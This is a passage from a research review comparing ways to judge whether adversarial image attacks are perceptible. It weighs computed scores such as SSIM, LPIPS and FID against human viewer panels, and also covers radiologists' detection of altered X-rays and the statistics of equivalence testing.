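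The evidence is better on what people notice when they do check, at least for radiologists. If the mammogram figures from Zhou and colleagues applied in a hospital where someone inspected every image, between 20% and 49% of the altered mammograms would both fool the software and escape notice, depending on which radiologist checked them. The radiologists also differed in how many genuine images they doubted. One caught 71% of the altered mammograms and accepted 94% of the genuine ones. Another caught 51% and accepted only 65%, and no hospital could function if it rejected a third of its genuine scans.

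Those radiologists knew that they were judging whether images were real. A study led by Mickael Tordjman tested what happens without that knowledge, using synthetic X-rays rather than adversarial ones. Seventeen radiologists rated the technical quality of 154 X-rays, half of them generated by ChatGPT, and the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026) clarifies that this means seven of the 17 radiologists. Once the radiologists knew that some X-rays were synthetic, they distinguished them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%.

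Images from newer generators may be harder to detect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to judge single X-rays as real or synthetic. The radiologists detected 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. They detected 56.1% of the images generated from text alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a real X-ray. Starting from a real X-ray is closer to what someone altering an existing scan would do.

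Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the synthetic X-rays of this second kind that the radiologist had missed, each beside a real one with the same disease. Detection improved, but some improvement was inevitable because the radiologists had to pick one image from each pair and would have been right half the time by guessing.

In ordinary work a radiologist would have neither the warning nor the pair, so d is probably lower than most of these experiments suggest. A polished attack still isn't necessarily more dangerous than a crude one, because the ranking depends on the difference in d between them. If hurried, unwarned checkers also miss the crude image, the attacker gains nothing from the polish.

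## The view that a computed score can measure quality

Measuring how often people notice an attack requires a human study, and researchers usually have too many images for one. Dai and colleagues tested seven attacks, each with and without their own modification, on 1,000 photographs. This produced 14,000 altered images at a single pixel limit, and they repeated much of the comparison at limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Li and colleagues paid each participant $15 to rate 320 images of simulated cars, and each image needed at least ten ratings. At that rate, 14,000 images would take about 440 participants and $6,600, and any change to an attack would require collecting the ratings again. A computer can score the same images in minutes or hours.

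A formula for image quality returns the same number whenever anyone runs it on the same images, whereas two groups of viewers may disagree. An attack or a defence can also use the formula at every step, thousands of times for one image, which no panel of viewers could match. Someone who favours scores need only believe that images with better scores usually look better to people, not that the formula works as human vision does.

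### From pixel differences to local structure

The simplest scores use only the differences between the two images. If δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to an image's n numbers, the Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the Lp norm is the total change, and p = 2 gives the L2 norm. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, so the L∞ norm measures only the largest change.

Each norm leaves something out. The L1 norm measures the total change to an image but not how that change is distributed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks that limit only this total, and added a cap on the change to any single value. In one comparison on ImageNet photographs, with the total change held equal, the cap cut the median largest change from 46% of the full range to under 2% and spread the alteration over about eight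 times as many values. This replaced a few glaring dots with a faint haze, though the L1 norm was the same.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the L2 norm on another scale. It starts from the mean squared error:

MSE = (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The 255 is the largest value in an 8-bit image. The result is in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller error.

SSIM, short for structural similarity, instead compares summaries of the two images. For an original x and an altered image x′, the formula, which Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, write out in equivalent notation, is

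SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2k + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the two images' average pixel values, and σ² and σ′² are their variances, which measure contrast. The covariance, k, is high when the images are light and dark in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical images score 1.

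Suppose a grey patch has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. One attack adds 10 to every pixel. Another adds 10 to a random half of the pixels and subtracts 10 from the rest. Both attacks change every pixel by exactly 10, so every Lp norm is the same. Both also have a mean squared error of 100 and a PSNR of 10 · log₁₀(65,025/100), or 28.1 dB.

SSIM separates them. Brightening raises the mean to 110 but leaves the contrast and the pattern alone, so only the first factor changes:

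(2 · 100 · 110 + 6.5) / (100² + 110² + 6.5) ≈ 0.995

The random pattern leaves the mean alone. It adds its own variance of 100 to the patch's 400, while the covariance stays at 400:

(2 · 400 + 58.5) / (400 + 500 + 58.5) ≈ 0.896

Most people would hardly notice a slightly brighter patch but would see the grain, so SSIM ranks the two correctly, which PSNR cannot do. The SSIM score also depends on the underlying image. The same grain would lower the score to 0.40 on a smooth patch of sky with a standard deviation of 2, but only to 0.98 on busy foliage with a standard deviation of 50. People likewise find noise much easier to see on a plain surface.

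Software normally calculates SSIM in a small window that slides across the picture, then averages the results. A badly damaged region can have little effect on that average. If 2% of the windows scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the image would still score 0.98, even if the damaged 2% covered the person's eyes. This probably helps explain why the face-swapped portrait in the study by Sharif and colleagues scored as high as 0.95.

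### Comparing what a network extracts

LPIPS, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, replaces these hand-written summaries with the internal signals of a neural network that someone has already trained to classify photographs. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, describe a simple version:

1. Feed each image through the network and record the outputs of several layers. Each layer produces a grid, with a list of numbers at every position that describes features such as edges or textures.
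2. Rescale each list so that its length, in the L2 sense, is 1. The comparison then depends on the mix of features at a position and not on their overall strength.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of the number of positions in its grid, so that large grids don't swamp small ones.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list, φ(x), and take the straight-line distance between the lists for the two images:

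d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

A lower score means a smaller difference. The original LPIPS also gives features different weights, learned from people's judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues left out these weights.

LPIPS scores depend on the network used to compute them. Distances from AlexNet, an early image classifier, tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50, a later one. Two papers may therefore both report an LPIPS of 0.3 for different amounts of distortion. This weakens the claim that scores are comparable across papers, unless researchers use the same version of LPIPS.

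The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, also relies on a network's features but compares two whole sets of images. Software passes every image through a classifier named Inception and records 2,048 features for each. For each set, it then calculates the average of every feature, m, and a table C of how the features vary together:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Tr means the sum of a table's diagonal. With only one feature, with standard deviations s and s′, the formula reduces to (m − m′)² + (s − s′)². FID is therefore low when the altered set has about the same averages and variety as the real set. It does not depend on which altered image came from which original.

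FID also needs many images. A table for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and Dai and colleagues estimated theirs from 1,000 photographs. They caution that FID is sensitive to sample size and to how the software prepares the images. Nafi and colleagues built an attack designed to keep its images looking good, and considered FID a poor guide for it because the score is noisy on small batches.

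### A test against human eyes

The best evidence for the view comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who measured how visible several attacks were and then checked which score tracked the results. They recruited viewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Viewers saw an ImageNet photograph and an adversarial version of it in random order, each for one second with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and answered whether the two were the same or different. The researchers used the share of "different" answers as the measure of an attack's visibility. They also included pairs of identical images, and viewers called only 4.1% of those different, so most were paying attention.

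The study covered seven attacks. Two limited pixel changes, using L∞ and L2. A third altered the numbers that a JPEG file uses to store a picture, a fourth slightly shifted parts of the picture, and a fifth recoloured it within a limit. The last two, which the researchers developed, limited LPIPS itself. Each attack ran at three strengths, and viewers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs. Visibility ranged from 6% for the weakest JPEG attack to 75% for the strongest recolouring.

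With AlexNet features, the average LPIPS for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible the attack was to people. ResNet-50 did nearly as well, and even an untrained network with random weights matched people's answers better than the L2 norm did. These results held across alterations as different as noise, warping and recolouring, which is strong support for a score that takes seconds to run.

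The result has a limited scope, though. The correlation is over at most 21 averages, and averaging removes most of the disagreement about single images, so a score could rank attacks well and still be a poor guide to whether a particular image looks wrong. Viewers also compared each altered image with its original, so the task measured indistinguishability. All seven attacks made limited changes to an existing photograph, whereas newer semantic attacks replace an object or redraw the scene.

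An LPIPS limit also doesn't determine how visible an attack will be. At a limit of 0.5, viewers noticed one of the two LPIPS-limited attacks 9% of the time and the other 27%. At a limit of 1, the figures were 25% and 45%. The less visible attack may not have used its whole allowance, but someone who knows only the limit could not tell. According to the paper, the more visible attack cut the best-defended ImageNet classifier to 2.4% accuracy "while remaining imperceptible". That result used the limit of 0.5, at which viewers reported a difference in 27% of the attacked pairs and 4.1% of identical pairs, so they could evidently see some of the changes.

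### Scores inside attacks and defences

The stronger of those two attacks shows how a score can steer an attack. It searches for the altered image x′ that maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

L measures how wrong the victim model's answer is, and d is the LPIPS distance. As long as d stays below the limit ε, the second term is zero and the attack only has to fool the model. Above ε, this penalty grows with d. The attack starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result's d exceeds ε.

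Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version of the same attack to train a defence. At each training step, they looked for the most damaging image within an LPIPS limit and trained the model to label it correctly. They then tested the model with five attacks not used in training (L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring). On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it gave the right label under all five attacks for 32.5% of the images, compared with 12.3% for the best model trained on a single ordinary attack and 0.5% for a model trained on L∞ attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 72.6% against 89.1% for a model with no defence.

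A defence trained within one LPIPS limit did much better against attacks its designers had left out, which is in a way better evidence for LPIPS than the correlation. Pixel norms give very different sizes to changes that people find about equally visible, so a norm limit wide enough to include mild warping would also admit enormous amounts of noise. LPIPS gives such changes similar sizes, so training within one limit exposed the defence to something like the whole range of faint changes.

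The attack by Nafi and colleagues uses SSIM in a similar role. It runs ten standard attacks, blends their results with adjustable weights, and passes the blend on for another round. It chooses the weights to minimise

1.3 · p + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

where p is the victim model's confidence in the correct label. Against one hardened model on small photographs, it reached an attack success rate of 99.77% with an SSIM of 94.43 on a 100-point scale. A rival attack that uses a diffusion process reached 79.14% with an SSIM of 83.18. Since the new attack trains on SSIM, its high SSIM is no great surprise. Its advantage on LPIPS and FID, which it did not train on, is more persuasive, although whether any score stays trustworthy once attackers optimise for it is a separate problem.

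### Cars that have no clean twin

The full-reference scores need an original image, and an attack on a physical object often has none. Someone who photographs a car with an adversarial pattern would also need a photograph of the plain car in exactly the same position and light. Li and colleagues therefore treated the naturalness of physical attacks as a no-reference problem. They also had reason to want a common measure, because of the 20 papers in their survey that described an attack as natural or stealthy, only five had tested this with people, and those five used very different procedures.

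The Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, published in 2023, has 2,688 images of simulated cars, seen from many angles and distances and in two kinds of light. The 126 participants rated the naturalness of the images while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Participants rated an attack as less natural when their gaze settled on the vehicle instead of wandering over the scene.

The researchers used both kinds of data to train a network that predicts naturalness from a single image. The network learns to reproduce people's ratings, including how uncertain they were, and to attend to the parts of the image they looked at. Trained on PAN, it beat the best scorer trained on other image-quality datasets by 64%. When both were trained on PAN, it beat the best rival method by only 3.4% on standard tests and 11% on tests of how well the methods generalise. Most of the gain therefore seems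 to come from training on ratings of adversarial patterns instead of blur and compression, and relatively little from the design of the network.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to score attacks on cars, but it also explains why the PAN score is not a general standard. A scorer for road signs or clothing would probably need its own ratings. Even for cars, a single view can mislead. One attack in the dataset looked more natural than another overall, but less natural at a distance of ten metres and at some angles, so Li and colleagues recommend reporting naturalness under several conditions.

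### Images made from a sentence

An image generated from a written instruction also has no original, and even a careful photographer could not supply one. Hu and colleagues introduced harmless counterparts, called exemplars, which serve as substitutes for the missing original and allow two measurements.

The first is a relative attack success rate:

relative rate = (pairs where the exemplar is labelled correctly and the attack succeeds) / (pairs where the exemplar is labelled correctly)

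If a model labels 80 of 100 exemplars correctly and the adversarial partners of 40 of those fool it, the attack's success rate is 50%. Pairs with a mislabelled exemplar don't count, because the generator may have drawn a poor picture. Even a weak attack can make a model mistake a great white shark for a tiger shark, so in one set of tests the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model got a broader category wrong.

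The second measurement is the distance between the two images, computed with LPIPS or multi-scale SSIM. If the exemplar clearly shows a canoe and the adversarial image is very close to it, the adversarial image presumably shows a canoe too. Hu and colleagues preferred this to using another model to check whether the image matches the instruction, because an attack might fool that model as well. They left FID out of their main results for a similar reason.

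The paper states that this reasoning assumes the generator has no incentive to produce a misleading exemplar. No person checks the exemplar, so a generator with such an incentive could satisfy both measurements with two nearly identical pictures that people would not call canoes, as long as the model labelled one of them "canoe".

Closeness to the exemplar is also different from visual quality. In one set of results, SD-NAE had by far the largest LPIPS distance between its paired images, at 0.457, compared with 0.023 for VENOM. But SD-NAE had the best score on CLIP-IQA, a no-reference metric that uses a model trained on captioned pictures, with 0.841 against 0.795. An attacker who needs a non-suspicious image might well prefer SD-NAE, because nobody outside the laboratory sees the exemplar. Comparing paired images also works only with generators that can produce a suitable pair, which limits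 its use as a common standard.

### Scoring whether the meaning survives

Neither approach directly measures whether a picture still means the same thing to a person. *LoViF 2026 Challenge on Human-oriented Semantic Image Quality Assessment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to predict this. Entrants received a reference image and a degraded version of it, and had to predict how well the degraded version kept the objects, attributes, relationships and overall meaning that people consider essential, regardless of whether it looked sharp or attractive. This is close to label preservation but more demanding, since a street scene could lose a pedestrian and still keep its label.

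The organisers supplied 510 pairs for training, 80 for validation and 160 for the final test. Thirty people labelled the validation and test pairs, and the organisers averaged their answers. Professional workers and an AI application labelled the training pairs. Six teams qualified for the final ranking, which combined two correlations with the human scores, one for the predicted values and one for their order. The winners combined three multimodal language models and scored 0.8724, taking 12 seconds per image. The third-placed team scored 0.8693, taking one second per image. It asked a single language model about details such as layout and the relationships between objects, and also used LPIPS and SSIM.

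These correlations are over individual pairs, which makes them harder to achieve than correlations over attack averages. But with only 160 test pairs, a correlation of this size has a sampling error of about 0.02, so the order of the top three probably means little. The contest also used images that had lost detail by accident, through processes such as compression, rather than images an attacker had deliberately altered. The 0.87 correlation can't be assumed to hold for adversarial images, especially since the top-scoring metrics are neural networks of a kind that attackers know how to fool.

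The contest was meant to open a new direction, and it has not yet produced a tool that other researchers can adopt as is. In January 2026, a call for papers at QoMEX (2026), a conference on multimedia quality, included the warning that "High pixel quality does not guarantee preserved meaning" and still invited ways to measure whether meaning survives.

### Many scores side by side

Dai and colleagues chose nine scores for their comparison. Six compare each image with its original: PSNR, LPIPS, a multi-scale SSIM, TOPIQ, a measure of change in the picture's coarse parts, and DISTS, which uses network features much as LPIPS does. The other three are FID and the no-reference metrics NIQE and CLIP-IQA. The nine do not include the PAN score, the exemplar method or the contest's semantic scorers. The researchers argue that no single score should decide quality, because scores can disagree about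 adversarial images and attackers can target them.

Their results for the seven unmodified attacks, all at the limit of 16/255, support the first part of that argument. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

| Attack | Attack success rate | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 0.343 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
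| DIM | 57.1% | 0.296 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.262 | 7.88 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

OPS has the best NIQE of the seven attacks and the worst FID. With PGD left out, the two scores rank the attacks in nearly opposite orders. FID also rises with the attack success rate, plausibly for a reason that has little to do with appearance. FID takes its features from an Inception classifier, and the researchers included an Inception classifier among the models they used to measure success. An attack that fools such a model has to shift its features, whether or not a person could see any difference.

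Two researchers who each relied on a different one of these scores could reach opposite conclusions about which attack looks best. Reporting all the scores prevents that but doesn't show which one to trust, so the practice is most useful when the scores agree. Dai and colleagues propose a modification that discourages an attack from pushing pixels to the limit. It improved eight of the nine scores for all seven attacks, and the ninth, FID, for six of them. That is good evidence of less distortion, but it is weaker than nine independent confirmations because most of the scores respond to the same pixel differences. The researchers also chose the modification's strength for each attack by its scores on the same 1,000 photographs.

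Scores are also hard to compare between attacks of different strength. PGD has the best LPIPS in the table, but it succeeds only a third of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore vary the pixel limit and compare attacks at equal success rates. To fool the models about half the time, MI-FGSM needed a limit of 22/255, while MDCSMEF needed only 6/255. Compared this way, the stronger attacks generally score better than PGD because they can reach its success rate with much smaller changes.

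Each score a paper reports measures distortion by its own formula, however many scores there are. Shirian and colleagues are unusually strict about not claiming more than their scores measure. When they capped the change to any single value at 4/255, one attack's median LPIPS fell by 68% and its DISTS by 62%. They write that this supports a claim of lower measured distortion, but not a claim that people cannot see the change or would prefer the result. The same 68% drop might make a glaring change faint or a faint change invisible.

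## The view that panels of ordinary viewers should decide

Whether a change is visible depends on who looks at it, so the direct way to find out is to ask them. Supporters of computed scores accept this in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues trusted LPIPS because it tracked the answers of paid viewers, and Li and colleagues trained their naturalness score on people's ratings. On this view, a score is a cheaper substitute for a panel and is wrong when the two disagree.

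One viewer isn't enough, because people differ in eyesight, patience and what strikes them as odd. Fazlija and colleagues therefore argue for a panel of ordinary people who all follow the same procedure. Several earlier papers on unrestricted attacks reported human judgments but typically left out details readers need to assess them, such as who took part, how the researchers chose the number of participants, or whether anyone checked that participants were paying attention.

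Viewers can steer an attack on simple pictures, as a score can, although panels are slower. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019), a program produces a small batch of altered versions of an image, and a person picks the few that look closest to the original. The program makes the next batch more like those picks, and the cycle repeats until the classifier errs. Asking the person about ten times was enough. Salamati and colleagues asked for picks because people are better at stating preferences than at putting numbers on them, and they found that different people's judgements of closeness agreed well. The images were simple (handwritten digits, CIFAR10 photographs and traffic signs), so a detailed photograph might need far more than ten questions.

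### The SCOOTER protocol

Fazlija and colleagues' SCOOTER protocol takes each participant about 18 minutes. The researchers recruit through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and use its filters to invite only people who report fluent English and normal colour vision.

Participants start with a colour-vision test, since many unrestricted attacks work by changing colours. They look at five plates of coloured dots. Most of the plates hide a digit, and a single mistake rules a participant out. In the first experiment, 17 of the 128 people invited failed, although all had told Prolific they were not colour-blind. Many people who failed never chose the "I don't see a digit" option, so the test probably caught carelessness as well as poor colour vision.

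The researchers next explain what counts as modified: filters, recolouring, added or removed objects, noise, greyscale and unnaturally sharp edges. They also warn that the real photographs date from the early 2000s and may look poor by today's standards. Participants then see six pairs of photographs, each with one real and one edited picture, and must spot the edited one in at least five. Another 16 people failed this test. The researchers made the edits by hand in photo software so that nobody would learn the look of a particular attack.

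In the main part, participants rate 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". Fifty are real photographs and fifty are adversarial images from a single attack, all drawn at random by the software. The other six are attention checks, of which three are glaringly corrupted photographs and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers exclude anyone who fails two or more checks. In the first experiment, five people failed, 16 dropped out or had technical trouble, and 74 of the original 128 remained.

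Participants earn £9 an hour, or £2.70 for each person who finishes, and those who fail a check receive less. A study with 50 valid participants costs about £215. Rating all 14,000 of Dai and colleagues' images would cost about $6,600, as estimated in the previous section. Running one SCOOTER study for each of their 14 sets of images would cost about £3,000.

Panels save effort by sampling, which limits what they can determine. In the study of Natural Color Fool, 61 participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered images, an average of fewer than two per image. That is plenty for estimating the attack's average rating, but it provides very little evidence about whether any particular image would pass.

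### Showing that two sets look alike

Suppose viewers rate real photographs 0.5 points higher than altered ones, and the standard error, which measures how much this gap would vary between panels, is 0.3. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be too surprising if the true gap were zero. Here the gap is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so the test finds no significant difference. This doesn't show that the two sets look alike, because the true gap could easily be a full point. Smaller panels give larger standard errors, so a researcher could make almost any attack seem undetectable by asking very few people.

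An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers fix a margin in advance, here 0.2 points, and start from the assumption that the true gap is at least that large. They then run two one-sided tests on the observed gap D, the average rating of real images minus the average rating of altered ones:

t₁ = (D + 0.2) / SE

t₂ = (0.2 − D) / SE

SE is the standard error. A large t₁ rules out the possibility that altered images look more realistic than real ones by 0.2 or more, and a large t₂ rules out the possibility that they look less realistic by 0.2 or more. The researchers may call the two sets equivalent only if both t₁ and t₂ are significant, which for a panel of this size means above about 1.7.

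If D is 0.05 and SE is 0.05, t₁ is 5 and t₂ is 3, so the attack passes. If a smaller panel finds the same D with an SE of 0.15, t₂ is only 1 and the attack fails, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference. Two sets can also differ significantly and still be equivalent. With D at 0.1 and SE at 0.03, the gap is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

Fazlija and colleagues calculate the standard error with a statistical model that allows for differences in how suspicious participants are and how odd the images are. Treating every rating as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

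The margin came from the first three experiments. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each experiment and recorded each group's average rating of real photographs. In the most variable experiment, these averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, just under 0.2 either side of the full panel's average of 0.92. A gap of that size could therefore come from the choice of participants alone.

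This is a good reason to ignore gaps smaller than 0.2, but it doesn't show that viewers start to notice an attack at 0.2. A margin for practical use would have to be based on what people do, such as how low a rating has to fall before a moderator looks again, and the simulation doesn't measure that. A security team could reasonably defend a looser margin.

### Six attacks and 346 viewers

The researchers ran six attacks against a ResNet-50 classifier, using the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs for each. Three attacks recolour the picture: Hosseini and Poovendran's shift of hue and saturation, Natural Color Fool, and cAdv, which recolours selected regions. The other three, DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP, use diffusion models. Participants saw only altered images that had fooled the classifier.

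| Attack | Attack success rate | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

No attack came near the margin of 0.2. Even AdvPP, which mainly sharpens edges and bends parts of the background, missed it by a factor of more than five. Natural Color Fool often adds strong colour to the whole picture, and cAdv leaves distinct patches. DiffAttack tends to make textures too smooth and to distort written text. Papers introducing such attacks had generally described the results as imperceptible.

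All six equivalence tests failed, and Fazlija and colleagues present this as significant evidence that people can tell the images apart. A failed equivalence test can't establish that by itself, because a test also fails when the study is too imprecise. In their follow-up study of a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the margin, so the test would have failed even if real and altered images had received identical average ratings. The evidence for a difference is the size of the gap in average ratings, which was 1.01 in the follow-up, or about five standard errors, and larger in all the main experiments.

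The ratings of real photographs also varied, although the photographs came from the same pool. They averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. That spread is more than twice the margin. Participants in the ACA and AdvPP experiments also took longer, at more than 8 seconds per image compared with about 6 in the others. Real photographs probably look more genuine beside obvious fakes than beside subtle ones, which make people doubt what is real. A rating of −1 may therefore mean different things in different experiments, so the gap between real and altered images is a safer basis for comparison than the rating of altered images alone. For example, the hue and saturation shift beats ACA on that rating but has the larger gap.

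The attack that fooled the model most often received the worst ratings, and the best-rated of the six fooled it least. The researchers conclude that attack success does not correlate with imperceptibility, but their figures hint at a trade-off between the two. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is about 0.7. Six attacks are too few to be sure, but GA-DMI-FSA fits the pattern, with a success rate of 3.6% and the smallest gap.

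An attack whose images look worse can do more harm if it succeeds much more often. Suppose checkers inspect every image and catch half of AdvPP's. By the harm formula from earlier in this report, AdvPP would then succeed unnoticed on about 4% of its attempts. Natural Color Fool would do more harm unless the checkers caught about 96% of its images. The ratings don't show whether they would, since a few of its images could look perfectly normal even with an average rating of −1.69.

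### Warned viewers and a hardened model

The most serious objection to these results is that the participants were looking for edits. The study's public title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", half of the ordinary images were altered, and a leaderboard rewarded accuracy. People on a social network have no such warning or incentive. Without a warning, only seven of the 17 radiologists in Tordjman's study noticed the synthetic X-rays.

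The definition of "modified" makes the experiment even less like everyday viewing. Participants were told to mark down unusual colouring, including greyscale, even if it was consistent across the picture. The hue and saturation attack often leaves a greyish tint, so a participant who followed the instructions would have rated many of its images as modified. Someone who came across the same picture online might take it for an old photograph or one with a filter. The ratings therefore measure whether people can see signs of editing, a stricter standard than whether they would suspect an attack.

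Warning participants is practical because each person can be taken by surprise only once or twice. Once asked whether a picture looks odd, they know to look for alterations. In a SCOOTER study, 50 people supply 2,500 ratings of altered images. If each person could give only one unprompted answer, that many ratings would require 2,500 people. The warned panel is best understood as a demanding test. An attack that passed it would probably get past an unwarned viewer too, but one that failed might still get past a hurried moderator.

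Another objection is that the victim model resisted faint changes, which may have forced the attacks to make cruder ones. The researchers wanted a realistic and demanding target, so they chose a version of ResNet-50 that its developers had trained to resist small pixel changes, up to 4/255. They acknowledge that the recolouring attacks look less conspicuous in the papers that introduced them. The choice of photographs may have added to the problem. To avoid easy successes, the researchers picked pictures that the model already classified correctly with high confidence, and these are presumably the hardest to attack subtly.

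They tried to check this objection without running a complete second set of studies. They ran the altered images through four ordinary classifiers and counted how many each image fooled. This count had almost no relation to the image's human rating, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08 for the six attacks. They take this as a sign that the poor ratings are not specific to one victim model. The check is limited because all of these images were made to defeat the hardened model, so it doesn't show how much fainter the changes could have been against an easier one.

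GA-DMI-FSA offers a better comparison because it builds its images on other models, without access to the victim, and looks for the smallest change that fools them. Only 108 of the 2,966 images fooled the hardened model. Viewers rated these at −0.52, almost the same as AdvPP's, so even an attack that aimed for small changes on other models left visible signs. But these 108 may be cruder than the rest, because they are the ones that fooled a hardened classifier. Studying the same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 would resolve this question. The researchers estimate that the human ratings alone would cost about $1,750.

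The panel was also unrepresentative. The median age was 29, against about 40 in OECD countries, and South Africans were overrepresented. Everyone used a desktop or laptop computer, but the researchers couldn't control the screens. The entry checks selected people who were good at spotting edits. These limitations seem to matter less than the warning or the choice of model. Ratings varied somewhat with age, but no age group rated real and altered images nearly alike. In the cAdv experiment, adding seven people who had spotted only four of the six edited pictures moved the average rating of altered images from −1.67 to −1.65. A two-point gap is unlikely to disappear in an older or less observant panel, though AdvPP's gap of 1.11 might shrink noticeably.

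### How the question changes the answer

Other researchers have used quite different tasks, and some of their results look much more favourable to attackers. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacked face-recognition systems by editing one feature of a portrait, such as hair colour or glasses. (This is a different attack from the hue and saturation shift, which some papers call SemAdv.) Viewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the original and altered portraits together for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more reasonable-looking one.

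In the study's strictest setting, where the model had to rate the altered face as a very close match to the target person, 77 people made 2,620 choices. They preferred the altered portrait 39.1% of the time, compared with 30.3% for a standard attack that changes individual pixels. Viewers clearly favoured the originals, because guessing would have given 50% and the study's error margin was about two percentage points. Qiu and colleagues described 39.1% as close to 50%, but they needed to fix in advance what margin would count as close, and they did not.

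With a looser matching requirement, viewers chose the altered portrait 45.4% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for the objection about SCOOTER's hardened model, since the same attack produced less convincing pictures when the requirement was stricter.

Even if the result had been exactly 50%, viewers might still have seen the edit. They could have noticed that one portrait had blond hair and the other black, and still found both equally reasonable. Preferences could also have cancelled out if some edits improved a portrait and others spoiled it. A SCOOTER participant, by contrast, would have seen only one of the two portraits and had to decide whether someone had tampered with it.

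In the labelling test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, viewers caught 42% of the altered images at a pixel limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean images at the larger limit and 6.9% at the smaller. The researchers point out that 58% of the altered images passed at the larger limit, which also seems to favor attackers. But viewers who almost never flag a clean image are being very cautious, so they miss many altered ones.

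Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. It assumes that each image looks odd to some degree, and that a viewer flags any image whose oddness exceeds a personal threshold. The ability to tell the two kinds apart is

d′ = z(share of altered images flagged) − z(share of clean images flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. At the larger limit, d′ is −0.20 − (−2.05), or 1.85. Viewers with the same ability but a neutral threshold would have caught about 82% of the altered images, at the price of flagging 18% of the clean ones. At the smaller limit, d′ is 0.88, which corresponds to catching 67% and wrongly flagging 33%. The viewers could see more than the headline figures suggest, and a prize for spotting fakes might have been enough to raise the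 catch rate. Which threshold matters for harm depends on the checker. A moderator with 1,500 items to get through can't afford to flag 18% of the clean ones.

The same study's selection test, in which people picked the 20 most perturbed of 40 images, is harder to interpret. The researchers told the ten participants that exactly half the images were perturbed, but all 40 were, ten by each of four attacks. The average rate across the attacks was therefore bound to be about 50%, however visible the changes were. People picked about 30% of the images from the study's own new attack and about 30% from one of its rivals. This shows only that these two attacks were harder to see than the other two, whose rates were 84% and 54%. Replacing the most conspicuous attack with a subtler one would have raised the new attack's rate, even if its images stayed the same.

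| Study | What viewers saw | Their task | Result if the changes were invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlija and colleagues | One image at a time | Rate it from "definitely modified" to "definitely real" | The same average rating as real photographs |
| Qiu and colleagues | Original and altered portrait together, for two seconds | Choose the more reasonable-looking one | Each chosen half the time |
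| Laidlaw and colleagues | Original and altered image in turn, for one second each | Answer "same" or "different" | "Different" as rare as for identical pairs |
| *Pushing the Frontier*, labelling task | 50 images, half of them altered | Label each "perturbed" or "clean" | Altered and clean images flagged equally often |
| *Pushing the Frontier*, selection task | 40 images, all of them altered | Pick the 20 most perturbed | About half of each attack's images picked, if all four attacks were invisible |

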